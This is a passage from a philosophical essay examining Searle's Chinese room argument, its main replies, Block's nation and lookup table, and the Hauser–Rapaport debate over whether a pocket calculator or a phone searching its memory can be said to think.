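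In the 1940s, decades before Searle's Chinese room, Turing wrote chess instructions that a person could carry out on paper without knowing that the symbols stood for chess moves. Searle added the question of what such a person understands. As late as 2001, Robert Damper complained that we can learn nothing from the thought experiment because a program that converses as well as the one in the room belongs to science fiction, a complaint that chatbots have since made obsolete.

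### From the room to a general argument

Searle later added a more general argument, which uses two terms from the study of language. The syntax of a set of symbols is their form and the rules for handling them, and their semantics is what they mean. The argument, as he gave it in 1984 and again in 1990, runs as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have mental contents, or semantics.
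3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. So programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

Searle offers the room as evidence for line 3. The man handles the Chinese symbols correctly by their shapes but never learns what any of them means.

Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, objected that line 4 doesn't follow if line 3 means only that some formal systems have no meaning. The symbols in a logic exercise may stand for nothing, but the exercise isn't a program that can hold a conversation, so it isn't evidence about whether such a program has meaning. The story of the room provides the missing example, because the man in it runs that kind of program. But then the story supports the conclusion by itself, and line 3 is unnecessary. Hauser also noticed that when critics challenge the story, Searle says that it rests on the simple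 truth of line 3. If so, he can't also use the story to support line 3.

Line 1 is doubtful too, because a program on a shelf does nothing, while a computer running it is a physical system in which some events cause others. David Chalmers made this point with a parody, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax doesn't suffice for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe doesn't suffice for making a cake.

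Searle argued in 1980 that a computer's electrical powers can't count in favour of its program, because the same program could run on water pipes, which lack those powers. The program guarantees only that each stage produces the next. This is correct, and it distinguishes programs from recipes, which specify their ingredients. But functionalists think a mental state needs only to produce the right further stages, so Searle's general argument can persuade them only if the Chinese room story does.

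Even if line 4 is true, it doesn't show that computers can't think. Hauser accuses Searle of using "strong AI" both for the theory that thinking consists in running a program and for the claim that computers can think, so that refuting the theory seems to refute the claim. Hauser says that beheading someone is enough to kill them, even though it is logically possible to survive a beheading. Similarly, running a program might in fact be enough to make our computers think even if it isn't enough in every conceivable case. Searle himself wrote in 1990 that he had not tried to prove that a computer cannot think. Concluding that a computer doesn't think when it searches its memory therefore requires a further premise about actual computers.

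### The systems reply

According to the most common reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system might. That system includes the man, the rules, the stored symbols and the scrap paper. Similarly, an English speaker understands English even though no single nerve cell in their brain does.

Searle finds it hard to take seriously the idea that a man doesn't understand Chinese but the man and some bits of paper together do. He replies by supposing that the man memorises the rules and symbols and does all the work in his head, without the room. The whole system is now inside the man, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, because it is just a part of him.

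This conclusion assumes that no part of a person can do what the person can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Copeland's counterexample that parts of our brains may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them ourselves.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, called the person who has memorised the rules Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll, after the man with two personalities in Robert Louis Stevenson's story. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy maintained that Jekyll does if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. Stevenson's characters take turns using one body, whereas here Hyde interprets a program that specifies Jekyll. McCarthy (1990), in *Notes for Chinese Room symposium*, offered a one-sentence refutation,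 that Searle confuses the mental qualities of one process with those of another process that the first is interpreting.

An interpreter, in the technical sense used here, is a program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out. If an interpreter runs the binary search, the search keeps track of where Novak could be, while the interpreter keeps track of which instruction comes next. The search can have a bug even if the interpreter has none. So programmers already have good reason not to assume that what is true of one process is true of the other, and McCarthy didn't invent the distinction just to answer Searle.

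In 1980 Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested a variant now called the virtual mind reply. They held that a running program can create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the whole system, much as a running video game creates characters. The philosopher David Cole supports this by arguing that if people outside the room ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't give Searle's height or breakfast. A single program might also answer in Chinese as one person and in Korean as another, each denying any knowledge of the other's language. One mind can't both know Korean and not know it, so Cole argues that if there is any understanding here, it belongs to neither the man nor the system.

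Searle considered the idea that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, but the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". That seems to be a mistake, because the man is the one who knows the order of the squiggles. If someone asked in Chinese what a hamburger is, the answer would be about beef and bread.

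Searle's better point was that his opponents' only ground for saying that something in the room understands Chinese is that the answers pass Turing's test, and he was questioning whether passing it is enough. He also thought that they would have to credit his stomach with understanding, since it too can be described as processing information. The stomach is a weak example, because nobody has found a way to describe digestion as answering questions, which the room does. But he is right that the systems reply gives us no reason to believe that Dr. Jekyll exists. It shows only that Mr. Hyde's ignorance isn't evidence against Dr. Jekyll's existence. This still damages Searle's argument, since he claimed to have refuted strong AI and not merely to have found it unsupported.

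### Robots and simulated brains

Most of us learned what a hamburger is by seeing and eating one, but the man in the room never encounters the things his symbols stand for. Some of Searle's critics therefore proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle replied that they had tacitly conceded that thinking is more than handling symbols, because they had added causal connections with the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot, in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this and still doesn't understand the symbols.

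The first part of this answer is correct, and it forces a believer in strong AI to say that a program needs the right surroundings. The second part again treats the man's ignorance as the robot's. Jerry Fodor objected in 1980 that a connection to the world that runs through a little man in the head may be the wrong kind, but that this doesn't show every connection is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which the robot smashes up Tokyo while Searle, unaware, follows his rules. Nobody would convict Searle, because he isn't the one doing it.

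The robot reply fits theories in which a state represents something because that thing causes it in the right way. These theories also bear on the address list, where replacing every name with a part number would leave the comparisons unchanged. The entry in slot 625 is about Novak because somebody who knew her typed it in, so its connection with her depends on that person's mind. A robot that recognised Novak's face and updated the entry whenever it met her would have its own connection with her. It would search the list by the same steps, so if its entry has a meaning that the phone's lacks, that meaning doesn't come from the search.

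Another group of critics proposed a program that copies the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. If a machine running it doesn't understand Chinese, they asked, how can the speaker? Searle found this an odd suggestion from people who believed that one could understand the mind without studying the brain. He then imagined the man in the room working with water pipes instead of symbols. The man opens and closes valves according to the program, each connection between pipes corresponds to one between nerve cells, and the right answers come out at the end. Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

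Searle could say what he understood in the original room, but nobody can report what it is like to be the plumbing, so we have only our feeling that plumbing doesn't understand anything. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland warned against trusting such feelings in 1990 with a story about a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. Light consists of electromagnetic waves, according to physics, and the moving magnet makes some. The man sees no light and concludes that the physics is wrong, but his waves oscillate far too slowly to be visible. Working through a program by hand might hide understanding in the same way. The comparison shows that our reaction to the room could be mistaken, but not that it is. Physicists can explain why waves that oscillate faster are visible, but nobody has a similar explanation of why handling symbols faster would produce understanding.

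Daniel Dennett argued that a creature too slow to cope with a changing environment isn't intelligent, however complex it is. Tim Maudlin denied that slowness rules out thought, and he seems right, at least about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, it wouldn't follow that we had never understood our own languages.

Zenon Pylyshyn asked what would happen if surgeons replaced someone's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the cells did. On Searle's view, it seems, the person would keep talking as before but at some point stop meaning anything by it. This is hard to believe but not contradictory, and meaning could fade gradually, as eyesight can. Searle's difficulty is saying which property of the cells the person has lost. He held that intentionality is a biological phenomenon, like photosynthesis or the production of milk,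 and that only something with the brain's causal powers could have it. He allowed that Martians might have these powers in a different material, and considered this an empirical question.

Hauser replied that even a successful experiment wouldn't exclude computers. The power of a petrol engine depends on the volume of its cylinders, but an electric motor produces power without cylinders. Similarly, if scientists found that brains think through some chemical process, computers might still think in another way.

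Searle's other defence was that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to make us wet, so nobody should expect a simulation of understanding to understand. But some simulations do produce the real thing. A simulated clerk really sorts, and Rapaport's composing program really composes. Searle assumes that understanding is more like rain than like sorting, which is the point in dispute.

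Critics also proposed a robot that combined a simulated brain with human behaviour. Searle agreed that we would find it irresistible to credit the robot with a mind, but only until we learned that it ran on a formal program. He had no real objection to the suggestion that engineers might one day build in whatever the brain has besides a program, but said that this was no longer the theory he had set out to refute.

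### Other minds and unconscious understanding

Searle's critics argued that we judge whether other people understand Chinese by how they behave, so we should draw the same conclusion about a computer that behaves the same way. Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out whether they do. He argued that understanding must be more than running a program and giving the right answers, because both happen in the room without any understanding of Chinese.

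This is a fair distinction, but it assumes the conclusion of the Chinese room argument, so it can't persuade someone who doubts that conclusion. It also leaves Searle with the question of whether behaviour alone is enough evidence of a mind. He gave two reasons for believing that dogs and monkeys have minds: we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and their eyes, noses and skin are made of similar stuff to ours. Only the first reason could apply to a computer, or to the visitors from space in the story Rapaport quotes.

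The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related puzzle about evolution. If a creature without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, natural selection could not favour understanding, and we could not explain why we have it. I think this is less serious than it looks, because natural selection works with whatever traits a lineage already has. Birds fly with feathers and bats with skin, and we can explain the feathers even though skin would also have worked. Similarly, understanding may be how brains came to produce intelligent behaviour, even if other devices could produce it another way.

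Searle infers that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese because the man is not conscious of understanding it. Hauser objects that he might understand it unconsciously. Our own sense of whether we understand a language normally agrees with what other people observe, but Searle's story is designed so that the two disagree. Hauser argues that siding with the man's own impression assumes that thinking must be conscious, which functionalists and behaviourists deny. He therefore thinks Searle must already accept this theory to draw the conclusion that is supposed to support it. Searle replied that the story doesn't depend on anyone's impressions and only reminds us that handling symbols is different from understanding them, which returns to line 3 of the general argument.

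The man's ignorance of Chinese isn't only a matter of how things seem to him, though Hauser is right that seeming not to understand differs from not understanding. The man can't answer when asked in English what the Chinese story was about, and he can't find a hamburger on a Chinese menu when he wants one. Anyone can observe these failures, so the case for unconscious understanding in the man is poor. The failures fit a case like Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde much better, since the knowledge shown in the Chinese answers is unavailable to the man who produces them.

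Hauser's objection is stronger against broader uses of the argument. The original story was about understanding, but by 2010 Searle was describing his conclusion as being about consciousness as well as intentionality. Someone who concludes that a computer isn't thinking because it isn't conscious of what it is doing needs an argument that thinking has to be conscious, and Searle's thought experiment doesn't provide one.

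### Block's nation and Block's table

Two years before Searle's paper, Ned Block imagined the population of China standing in for the cells of a brain. Each citizen has a telephone and a list of numbers. When the phone rings, the citizen calls the numbers on the list without saying anything. The lists make the calls follow the same pattern as the signals in the brain of a person in pain. Block asked whether the nation would then be in pain, although no citizen felt any.

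Anatoly Dneprov's Soviet science fiction story "The Game" had used a similar arrangement in 1961. In the story, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

Block's nation tests whether filling the right causal roles is enough for feeling, whereas Searle's room is about understanding. One can answer the two questions differently. Block doubted that the nation would feel anything, yet he was among the first to defend the systems reply to Searle. The nation also avoids the weakest step in Searle's argument, because no citizen runs the whole program. Nobody is tempted to settle the question by asking one citizen, so we have to consider the nation itself. We still have a strong intuition that a nation can't be in pain, which Cole has tried to weaken. He imagines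 that each of his own nerve cells is conscious and finds it ridiculous that a crowd of cells like itself could add up to somebody who understands English.

In a 1981 paper, *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block described a machine that looks up its replies in a table. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of a certain length. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line, and it continues this way until the conversation ends. It could pass Turing's test, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

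If the judge can choose from 1,000 sensible remarks at each of ten turns, and the programmers supply one reply to each, the table would need 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, conversations. Nobody could write them all, but if they existed in alphabetical order, the binary search from the beginning of this report would find the right one in at most 100 comparisons. So this imaginary machine could converse fluently with little more than the four-line program and a very long list.

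Block's lookup table shows that good answers aren't enough and that how a machine produces them matters. Functionalists can agree, because the machine works nothing out and has no states that play the part of beliefs or wishes. Searle goes much further and says that no program would be enough. His story doesn't distinguish the table from a program that reasons about restaurants or one that copies a brain, so a reader who is picturing something like the table may agree too quickly about the other two.

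McCarthy made a similar complaint in 1990, saying that both sides had kept the discussion far too general. He wanted to exclude programs such as Eliza, an early chatbot that looks for certain words and rearranges the user's sentences, because he didn't believe that they understand anything either. In his version, the rules must produce answers that could come from someone who knows what an educated Chinese person knows. They also must not let the man translate the questions into English, since he could then answer them from his own knowledge.

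### The two small programs in the room

The room can also run the binary search. The man has 1,000 numbered cards with names in Chinese characters, and a rule book that lets him tell from the shapes which of two names comes first. When someone passes in Novak's name, the man checks the same three positions as the computer did and passes back the number 625.

He has searched the cards in the ordinary sense. He was looking for a match, he knew that he was looking, and he stopped when he found it. He doesn't know that the shapes are names, that this name is Novak's, or that Novak exists, but a clerk who could read the cards would make the same three comparisons. It is striking that the man in the original room answers questions about a story without following it, because we expect anyone who answers such questions to have followed the story. We don't expect someone who matches cards to know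 what is on them. The room therefore gives us no reason to deny that a computer searches and, if anything, shows that one can search without understanding the entries.

The man could know even less if the rule book gave every shape a number and its only instructions were to subtract one number from another, see whether the result is below zero, and turn to a certain page. He would then carry out a search without knowing that he was looking for anything. A computer is more like this man than like the man with the cards, except that it doesn't know that it is subtracting.

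After two comparisons, the man's slips of paper for *low* and *high* show that the wanted card is in positions 501 to 749, even if he has no idea what the slips are for. The room therefore contains information that the man lacks, and McCarthy could call it a belief of the whole arrangement. But the systems reply was plausible for the Chinese conversation because the answers drew on a wide knowledge of restaurants, breakfasts and much else, whereas this room can't answer a question about who Novak is. Any mind in the room other than the man's would have only two numbers, which hardly meets McCarthy's further conditions for understanding.

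To run the program that selects a sorting method, the man counts the cards and works out both formulas. If the formula for insertion sort gives the smaller number, he opens a blue binder containing that routine. Otherwise he opens a red binder containing quicksort. He can even explain that he chose the binder because the rules send him to the one with the smaller number. But he doesn't know the programmer's reason for that rule, which is that a smaller number means less work.

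Nothing else in the room knows this either. If someone had put the wrong routine in each binder, the man would carry on as before, and nothing in the rules or on the slips would reveal the mistake. A larger program could count the comparisons each routine makes, check the count against the estimate, and swap the binders when the two disagree. That would strengthen the case that something in the room knew what the numbers were for, although the man might still know no more than before.

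### Is execution in the eye of the observer?

These arguments assume that the man, like a computer, runs a program. Searle (1990) questioned that assumption in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association. He said that the molecules in a wall could count as running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in their movements has the same structure as the program.

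The search for Novak can easily be mapped onto the molecules of a wall. Someone could record how the molecules are arranged at noon, one second later and two seconds later. The three arrangements differ because molecules never stop moving. If the first stands for "checking 500", the second for "checking 750" and the third for "checking 625", then under this code the wall has looked up Novak. Putnam, who had done much to establish functionalism, turned against it. In 1988 he argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, meaning any device with a limited number of states, such as Turing's wheel with the lamp.

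Searle thought he had a deeper argument than the one about the wall. As Preston reconstructs it in a conference paper, computation depends by definition on syntax, and syntax exists only relative to an observer, so computation also exists only relative to an observer. A computer has voltages whether or not anyone is looking, but somebody has to treat them as ones and zeros. If this is right, we could never discover that a brain or a machine is running a program, because there would be no such fact to discover. Searle said he should have seen this ten years earlier.

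Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, was answering Putnam, but his answer also applies to the wall. For a thing to implement a program, each of its states must cause the next, and it must be such that it would have passed through other states if it had started differently or received other inputs. Passing through a series of states that we can label afterwards isn't enough. The code for the wall covers only three moments on one day. In a computer, a request for Abbott would have led from 500 to 250, but nothing about the wall makes this true of it, and the wall has no way to receive a request.

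Chalmers found that this requirement is too easy to meet for automata that take no input. Anything containing a clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it will pass if the code is ingenious enough. So he also required separate parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the machine, a condition that phones meet and walls don't. In the binary search, *low* and *high* would each need its own place in the machine, and a change in either would have to alter the next position in the right way.

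This answers the argument about the wall, and I think most of the deeper argument too. People decide which voltages to call one and zero, but whether the machine then does what the program prescribes for Novak, Abbott and the other 998 names depends on the machine. Physics textbooks don't mention ones and zeros, but they don't mention hearts either, and nobody concludes that hearts exist only for observers.

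Searle's later claim that running a program is only a matter of interpretation also fits badly with the Chinese room argument, which depends on its being a fact that the man runs the program while understanding nothing. If the later claim is right, whether he runs the program is itself a matter of interpretation. Searle could reply that strong AI fails either way, since the room refutes it if computation is real and it has no clear meaning if computation isn't. But if a computer is in itself only a piece of electronics, the principle that syntax doesn't suffice for semantics doesn't establish anything about what electronics can do.

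*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim. Bishop argued that, over a limited time, every open physical system goes through the same series of states as an automaton running a given program on a given input. If going through these states were enough for consciousness, there would be consciousness everywhere. Chalmers can answer that such a system, unlike the automaton, would not have gone through the right states if the input had been different. But suppose an engineer removes from a robot every circuit that it won't happen to use in the next minute. The robot will do what it would have done anyway, and it is hard to see how removing idle circuits could end an experience.

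The same operation does change a search. If the engineer removes everything that would have sent the machine to 250 for Abbott, the machine will still go from 500 to 750 to 625, but it will now do this whatever name anyone types, so it is no longer looking for Novak.

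## Whether a pocket calculator thinks

A pocket calculator that shows 11 when someone enters 2 + 9 would have shown 12 for 2 + 10, so it does more than run through a fixed series of states. But the philosopher Fred Dretske (1985) argued in *Machines and the mental* that such a machine does not think, because its symbols mean nothing to it.

Someone who believes that dogs are animals has usually met dogs, and seeing or hearing another can bring the word "dog" to mind. A programmer can store the same sentence in a computer, but no dog has ever made the computer produce its symbol for dogs. Dretske thought that causal links of this kind, which run through the senses, make our words mean what they do. Without them, a computer's symbols mean something only to the people who type them in and read the results. Searle had reached a similar conclusion by considering what he would understand in the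 Chinese room. Dretske's argument doesn't depend on anyone's report of what they understand, and an engineer could check whether a particular machine has these causal links.

Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, applied the point to arithmetic by separating what a person does with an instrument from what the instrument itself does. A pen leaves ink on a contract, but only the person holding it signs. A kettle, however, heats the water itself. Dretske in effect classed adding with signing, as something a person does with an instrument. In his view, a computer only moves electrical impulses around, and people assign numbers to them. The impulses would be information about numbers only if they mattered to the computer itself.

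The pen is a clear case because signing creates an obligation, and a pen can't have obligations. The calculator is less clear because its user only presses the keys and reads the display, while someone using an abacus carries out every step by moving the beads.

### Hauser's syllogism

Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, defended the calculator. He named his own calculator Cal and argued as follows:

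1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

Both premises sound obvious on their own, yet most people reject the conclusion. The argument is valid as long as each word keeps its meaning. Banks lend money and the Danube has banks, but it doesn't follow that part of the Danube lends money, because "banks" changes its meaning. So anyone who rejects the conclusion must either deny a premise or show that "calculate" or "think" changes its meaning too.

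Hauser considered four features that Cal might lack: consciousness, autonomy, intentionality and unity. He insisted that any test of thinking must apply to people as well as machines. He rejected a test if people would fail it, or if nobody could tell whether they had passed.

He also noticed that the debate had reversed since the seventeenth century. Philosophers used to deny that animals have minds because animals can't do mathematics, and now they deny that computers have minds because computers lack the emotions and senses that animals have. Descartes denied that any animal has a mind partly because he couldn't believe that oysters and sponges have one, and people may deny that any computer has a mind because they can't believe that calculators do.

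Hauser first presented the essay at a philosophy meeting in Chicago in April 1991, where Rapaport commented on it. Their joint report, *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005), contains the essay, Rapaport's comments and Hauser's reply.

### Consciousness and autonomy

Many people would say that Cal doesn't really calculate because it has no conscious experience. Hauser replied, much as Turing had replied to Jefferson, that by this standard we would have to doubt that other people think. We don't doubt it, and shouldn't, so he concluded that we don't decide what thinks by looking for consciousness.

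But we can recognise a thing by features that don't make it what it is. People recognised gold by its colour and weight long before anyone knew which atoms make it gold. Thinking could likewise require consciousness even though we recognise thinkers by what they say and do. Most people could also give a reason to believe Cal isn't conscious, since it has no nervous system and does nothing to suggest that it feels anything. They would still have to show that calculating requires consciousness, which is harder.

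Rapaport imagined adding two numbers in his head while a calculator added the same two. There would be two processes, and he would be conscious of at least one of them. He also imagined that he had never learned to add but had instructions for pressing the calculator's buttons. He would be adding by using the calculator, yet he could truthfully say that he didn't know how to add. He wondered whether it would be better to say only that some adding was going on.

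The autonomy objection is that Cal has no will of its own and can only do what we tell it. Hauser asked how we know that we are any different. We can't use an inner sense of freedom to know this of anyone else, and without that sense we may not even know it of ourselves. The objector has to prove that some human acts are free in a way that no computer's acts could be, and Hauser had no idea how to do that without appealing to the inner sense.

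Rapaport added that calculators do things their designers never explicitly programmed. On many models, pressing 3, then ×, then = twice gives 27, because each press of = multiplies by 3 again. This is no more a sign of freedom than the surprises Turing's machines gave him. Freedom seems irrelevant to arithmetic anyway. An accountant adding up a column can't choose the total. She can refuse to do the sum, which Cal can't, but that doesn't affect whether working it out is thinking.

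### Helen Keller and the numerals

Hauser took the objection from intentionality more seriously, though only in Dretske's version. He suspected that Searle's version restated the objection from consciousness, because Searle seemed to allow no public test of whether symbols mean anything to a machine.

Against Dretske, Hauser pointed out that someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red and that red is a colour. She can also know that colours are, roughly, properties that sighted people detect by eye, much as people detect tones by ear. The American author Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in early childhood, wrote books full of words for things she could neither see nor hear. Hauser argued that on Dretske's account most of those words would have meant nothing to her, or much less than they mean to us, which he found absurd.

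Rapaport sympathised but replied that even Keller had causal contact with things through touch. Her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. The example is therefore compatible with a causal theory in which a few words link directly to the world and a person learns others by description. Hauser allowed that some such links might be necessary. Rapaport (2010), in *Yes, She Was!*, later defended the bolder claim that Keller had escaped from something like a Chinese room by connecting symbols with one another. His critic Jason Ford had objected that Rapaport and Searle meant different things by "syntax" and "semantics".

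Numbers are a harder case for Dretske, because nobody can see the number two and it doesn't cause anything. Hauser thought the only causal account available was that someone means two by "2" if she can reliably produce "2" when she comes across pairs of things. But those things need not be outside her. A person cut off from every outside sensation could still count her breaths, or the times she carried a digit in a mental sum. If that is enough contact with the world, Cal has enough too, provided it can count key presses or repetitions of a loop.

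Rapaport objected that Cal can't count its key presses because it is only a pocket calculator. He proposed that Cal connects numerals with numbers in another way, with the numerals on its keys and display and the numbers as data structures in its circuits. Dretske could answer that these data structures are just more numerals, and Rapaport admitted that this was arguable.

Arithmetic strengthens the case for the machine in a way that neither of them mentions. The names in the address list could become part numbers without affecting the search, but a calculator's symbols can't be reinterpreted as freely. If "2" stood for nine and "9" for two, its answer of 4 to 2 + 2 would be false. If every numeral stood for double its usual number, all the additions would still be true, but 2 × 3 = 6 would mean that four times six is twelve. This reading would work only if × also changed its meaning. So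 Cal's answers, taken together, fit the ordinary meanings of its symbols far better than the entry in slot 625 fits Novak. Dretske could accept this and say that the fit makes no difference to Cal, which would operate the same way if everyone misread its display.

### The laptop that emulates a calculator

Philosophers since Plato have argued that a mind, unlike a body, has no parts. Hauser considered a more modest version of this idea, that something thinks, or even calculates, only if it has enough connected mental abilities of different kinds. Cal seems to have at most one such ability.

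A laptop is more flexible because it can run many programs, so Hauser imagined programming one, called Sparky, to emulate Cal by doing the same sums in the same steps. He thought it odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't, merely because Sparky can also do other things. Dretske himself had remarked that we don't consider people incapable of love because they can't do calculus. He saw no better reason to deny that a computer solves problems just because it never feels sick.

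Hauser challenged his opponents to say which other abilities are necessary, how many, and why. Searle had suggested in 1983 that abilities develop in a certain order, with perception before language. One could infer from this that nothing can calculate unless it can perceive. In his later paper on the Chinese room, Hauser answered that calculators give at least as much reason to conclude that calculation doesn't require perception. But the two inferences assume opposite answers to whether calculators really calculate.

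Hauser also proposed a test under which a machine calculates if he could carry out its procedure by hand and would be calculating when he did so. Suppose Cal adds in binary notation, in which 2 is 0010 and 9 is 1001. A child could find the sum by writing one number above the other, then putting 1 below each column that contains a 1 and 0 below the others. (Other sums need rules for carrying.) She gets 1011, which is eleven.

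If nobody has told the child that these are numbers, we might say she is adding without knowing it. She would certainly be thinking, but about marks on paper rather than two and nine. This supports Hauser's premise that Cal calculates. But it weakens his premise that calculating is thinking, which seems obvious largely because people who calculate usually know what they are working out.

### Minimal and maximal thinking

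Rapaport agreed that Cal calculates, since he believed anything that executes an algorithm for arithmetic does arithmetic. He thought whether it also thinks depends on how strictly "think" is defined. Something thinks in the minimal sense if it has at least one mental ability, and in the maximal sense if it has all or most mental abilities, roughly enough to pass Turing's test.

He concluded that Hauser's argument is sound for minimal thinking but not very exciting. He compared it to the claim that thermostats have beliefs, which he also accepted in a very weak sense. For maximal thinking, the argument fails because not everything that calculates thinks. Cal doesn't know what a number is, and it can't set itself a problem or interpret its own answer.

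Rapaport didn't think Sparky was a maximal thinker either. In his view, word processing isn't a mental ability, and the programs on an ordinary laptop have little to do with one another. He imagined a version of Lotus 1-2-3, then a popular spreadsheet, that combined an unlimited number of programs, including a calculator, a word processor, a database and email, all sharing their data. He allowed that a computer running it might think. He also believed that all thinking is computing, but rejected the converse.

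Rapaport asked how minimal thinking can be. He considered a calculator that can only add, then one that can add only 2 and 3. He then considered a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other, a device he credited to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, followed by a slip of paper with the whole equation on it, a book of mathematical tables and an encyclopedia. He suspected that the boundary lies between physical devices that execute programs and texts that only record things, though he wasn't sure.

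In his reply, "The Sense of 'Thinking'", Hauser argued that the minimal claim is interesting because Searle and Dretske both deny it, as Descartes would have. By "thinking" he meant having some mental properties, such as seeing, detecting, knowing, calculating, wanting or seeking. He denied that the word has a separate, maximal sense. His cat, Mary Jane, can't add and would fail Turing's test, but she knows where her food bowl is and often wants to go out. If passing the test were necessary for thinking as we do, she wouldn't think as we do. Turing himself had dropped the idea that passing was necessary, as Ned Block notes in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*.

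Hauser added that Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. This is a good answer to the claim that "think" is ambiguous, but it is less useful for deciding what to call a thinking thing. A child with one coin has money in the same sense as a millionaire but isn't rich. Rapaport could therefore accept that Cal has a mental property in the same sense as people do and still deny that it has much of a mind. Hauser could agree, because he claimed only that Cal has at least one kind of mental state, not that it is a conscious or autonomous self. Both would still disagree with Dretske, who thinks Cal has no mental properties at all.

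Hauser and Rapaport also disagreed about how to read a dictionary definition of "think". Hauser's dictionary listed judging, reasoning, inferring and deciding, among other activities, and he took any one of them to be enough. Rapaport replied that such a definition requires all of them. Hauser seems to be right about the dictionary, since one that listed cars, buses and trams under "vehicle" wouldn't mean that a vehicle has to be all three. But Hauser conceded that Descartes, in defining a thinking thing, surely meant something that can do all the activities he listed, including doubting, understanding and willing.

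### A derived use of "calculate"

Followers of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein also object to the premise that Cal calculates, but for a different reason from Dretske's. Wittgenstein wrote that we say something thinks only if it is a human being or like one. He also imagined a calculating machine that had come into existence by accident. An animal walks across its keys and the machine outputs the product of two numbers, though nobody has posed the problem and there may be nobody to use the answer.

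In 1971 Anthony Kenny used the term "homunculus fallacy" for applying words for what human beings do to things that aren't sufficiently like human beings, such as brains. If we explain how a woman remembers a face by saying that her brain remembers it, we still have to explain remembering. Peter Hacker has developed similar objections. On this view, we learn the word "calculate" from people, who can make a mistake, notice it, correct it and explain how they got the answer. Searle likewise describes a person doing long division as consciously following the steps of an algorithm. We then apply "calculate" to machines in a derived sense, because they give results that somebody would otherwise have to calculate.

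A derived use of a word can still be literal, as when we call a diet healthy because of what it does for healthy people. Hauser uses the example of a cherry farmer's spreadsheet to argue for treating "calculate" similarly. He suggests that the accountant's figures are about the farm's debts and income partly because of the accountant's role in a division of labour, and that the spreadsheet now plays much the same role. He thinks this is mainly why we describe the accountant and the spreadsheet in the same terms.

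This reply answers the charge that we are speaking figuratively, but it doesn't make the syllogism sound. When engines replaced sails, people went on saying that ships sailed, and they meant it literally, but a ferry that sails at noon doesn't need wind. A word can be literally true of something new without keeping all its old implications. So even if Cal literally calculates, Hauser still has to show that its calculating is thinking. His best reason for calling it thinking is that Cal can follow the same steps as a person, but so can the child who doesn't know that she is adding.

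### From calculating to searching memory

Here is the same argument about a phone that looks up a contact:

1. Searching memory is thinking.
2. The phone searches its memory.
3. So the phone thinks.

This argument is weaker than the one about Cal because the word "memory" has two senses. A person who searches her memory tries to recall something she once learned or experienced. A phone's memory is a row of slots that hold whatever somebody put there. Kenny distinguished containing information from knowing it, and a railway timetable contains departure times without knowing when any train leaves. It is doubtful that a phone has memory in the human sense, and if "memory" just means a store of records, it is not obvious that searching it is thinking.

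Suppose, then, that the premise about thinking is only that searching memory is thinking. Hauser could point to seeking and detecting, which are on his list of mental properties. But anyone who seeks something normally wants to find it, and the phone's owner, not the phone, wants Novak's number. Without that desire, searching is just testing one item after another until something fits. Some coin-sorting machines do the same when they roll a coin past holes of increasing size until it drops through one.

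Rapaport's boundary separates an encyclopedia from a phone that looks things up in one. That seems right, because the encyclopedia does nothing. But a word processor is on the same side of the boundary as the phone, and Rapaport denied that word processing is a mental ability. Grouping name lookup with adding rather than with word processing therefore requires a further reason.

To find position 625, the binary search adds 501 and 749 and halves the result. So if calculating is thinking, the phone thinks when it looks for Novak, but only because it calculates. A washing machine that works out how many minutes are left would think for the same reason. Hauser could accept both conclusions, but neither would show that searching is a kind of thinking.

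People sometimes think by searching. Someone who can't recall Novak's name may go through the alphabet, asking herself whether it began with K, L or M, until N brings it back. She knows whose name she wants, and she rejects the ones that sound wrong. When a name just comes to her, she does nothing like this. Her brain may carry out some kind of search, and that may be part of recalling the name, but a part of thinking need not be thinking. Moving one's eyes along a line is part of reading, but a machine could move glass eyes along a line without reading it.

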